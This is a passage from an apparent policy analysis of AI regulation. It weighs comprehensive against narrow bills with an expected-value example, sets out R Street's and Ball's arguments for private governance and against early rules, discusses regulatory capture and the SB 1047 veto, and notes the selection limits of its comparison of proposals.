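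An invented example shows how these disagreements interact. Suppose a comprehensive bill is worth 100, of which 70 comes from rules on the worst risks. It has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected value is 40. Narrow laws on the other risks are worth 30 and have an 80% chance of passing, so their expected value is 24. The narrow route is better only if rules on the worst risks would still have more than about a 23% chance of passing later (16/70). For somebody who thinks those rules are worth 90 of the 100, the narrow laws have an expected value of only 8, and the later chance has to exceed about 36% (32/90). Both thresholds would be higher if the comprehensive bill could be tried a second time.

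### The argument that blocking is healthy

Some people think it is usually right for a broad law to fail. The R Street Institute argues that competition already serves AI's customers well. It says the technical lead has alternated among five or six companies, with ten more close behind, and that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Expensive rules could end this by keeping new companies out. R Street also expects public regulation to displace the system it prefers, in which several private bodies would compete to set rules. A careless body would lose its reputation and its customers, and it would be harder for one company to capture them all.

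A separate worry is that rules may come too early, as they did in the EU, which adopted duties for high-risk systems before the technical standards existed and then had to postpone the duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that rules based on a model's characteristics become outdated. Thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed some of the most capable systems, and a threshold that covers only the leading developers today will eventually cover much smaller firms. Ball also doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough.

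Ball would let developers choose to accept oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is a kind of compensation, and the proposal resembles the first version of California's SB 813, which legislators cut back before it passed. Ball also accepts that regulating only the uses of AI would not be enough, which his 2024 essay against SB 1047 did not say.

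These cases only partly support the fear of regulatory capture. SB 53 exempts small rivals from its heaviest duties, which incumbents trying to hurt them would not want. The FRONTIER Act, which would cover some start-ups, fits the theory somewhat better. But if large companies can shape laws to their advantage, they can also block laws that would have helped the public, so a bill's failure is not evidence that it was bad.

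R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model for private oversight, but before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the issuers of those securities paid for the ratings. Reputation works best as a check when customers suffer from a bad product and can tell who was responsible, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who weren't customers.

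Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may be the best example of a case where blocking a bill was useful. The law that followed became a model for other states, but it came a year later and without the bill's strictest duties, so whether the veto was worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Delay makes more sense when a mistaken rule would be hard to repeal and the harm it is meant to prevent could be repaired. Waiting for better evidence is riskier when the harm would be irreversible.

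### Limits of the comparison

Ten of the 13 proposals are American, and the oldest AI law in the table dates from May 2024. Several of the laws have not taken full effect, so how long they will last is partly a guess. The cases are also not independent, because SB 53 grew out of SB 1047 and Illinois copied much of SB 53. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a study of 1,804 bills by the civil liberties group and a research centre at Brown University, points out that legislators often borrow and refine one another's wording.

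The choice of cases also favours bills that passed. Seven of the 11 AI proposals in the table (64%) became law. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted (about 12%), according to Broadband Breakfast. VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, counted over 150 federal AI bills in 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. Bills that die without a hearing leave little to study, but Olson's theory suggests that this is how well-organised opponents would win, so the table may understate their influence.

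The state studies have similar gaps. Parinandi and colleagues' data end in 2022, before most legislators had heard of ChatGPT, and Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments in November 2026. After the next legislative sessions, researchers will be able to test the effect of party control better by comparing what the same states pass before and after the change.
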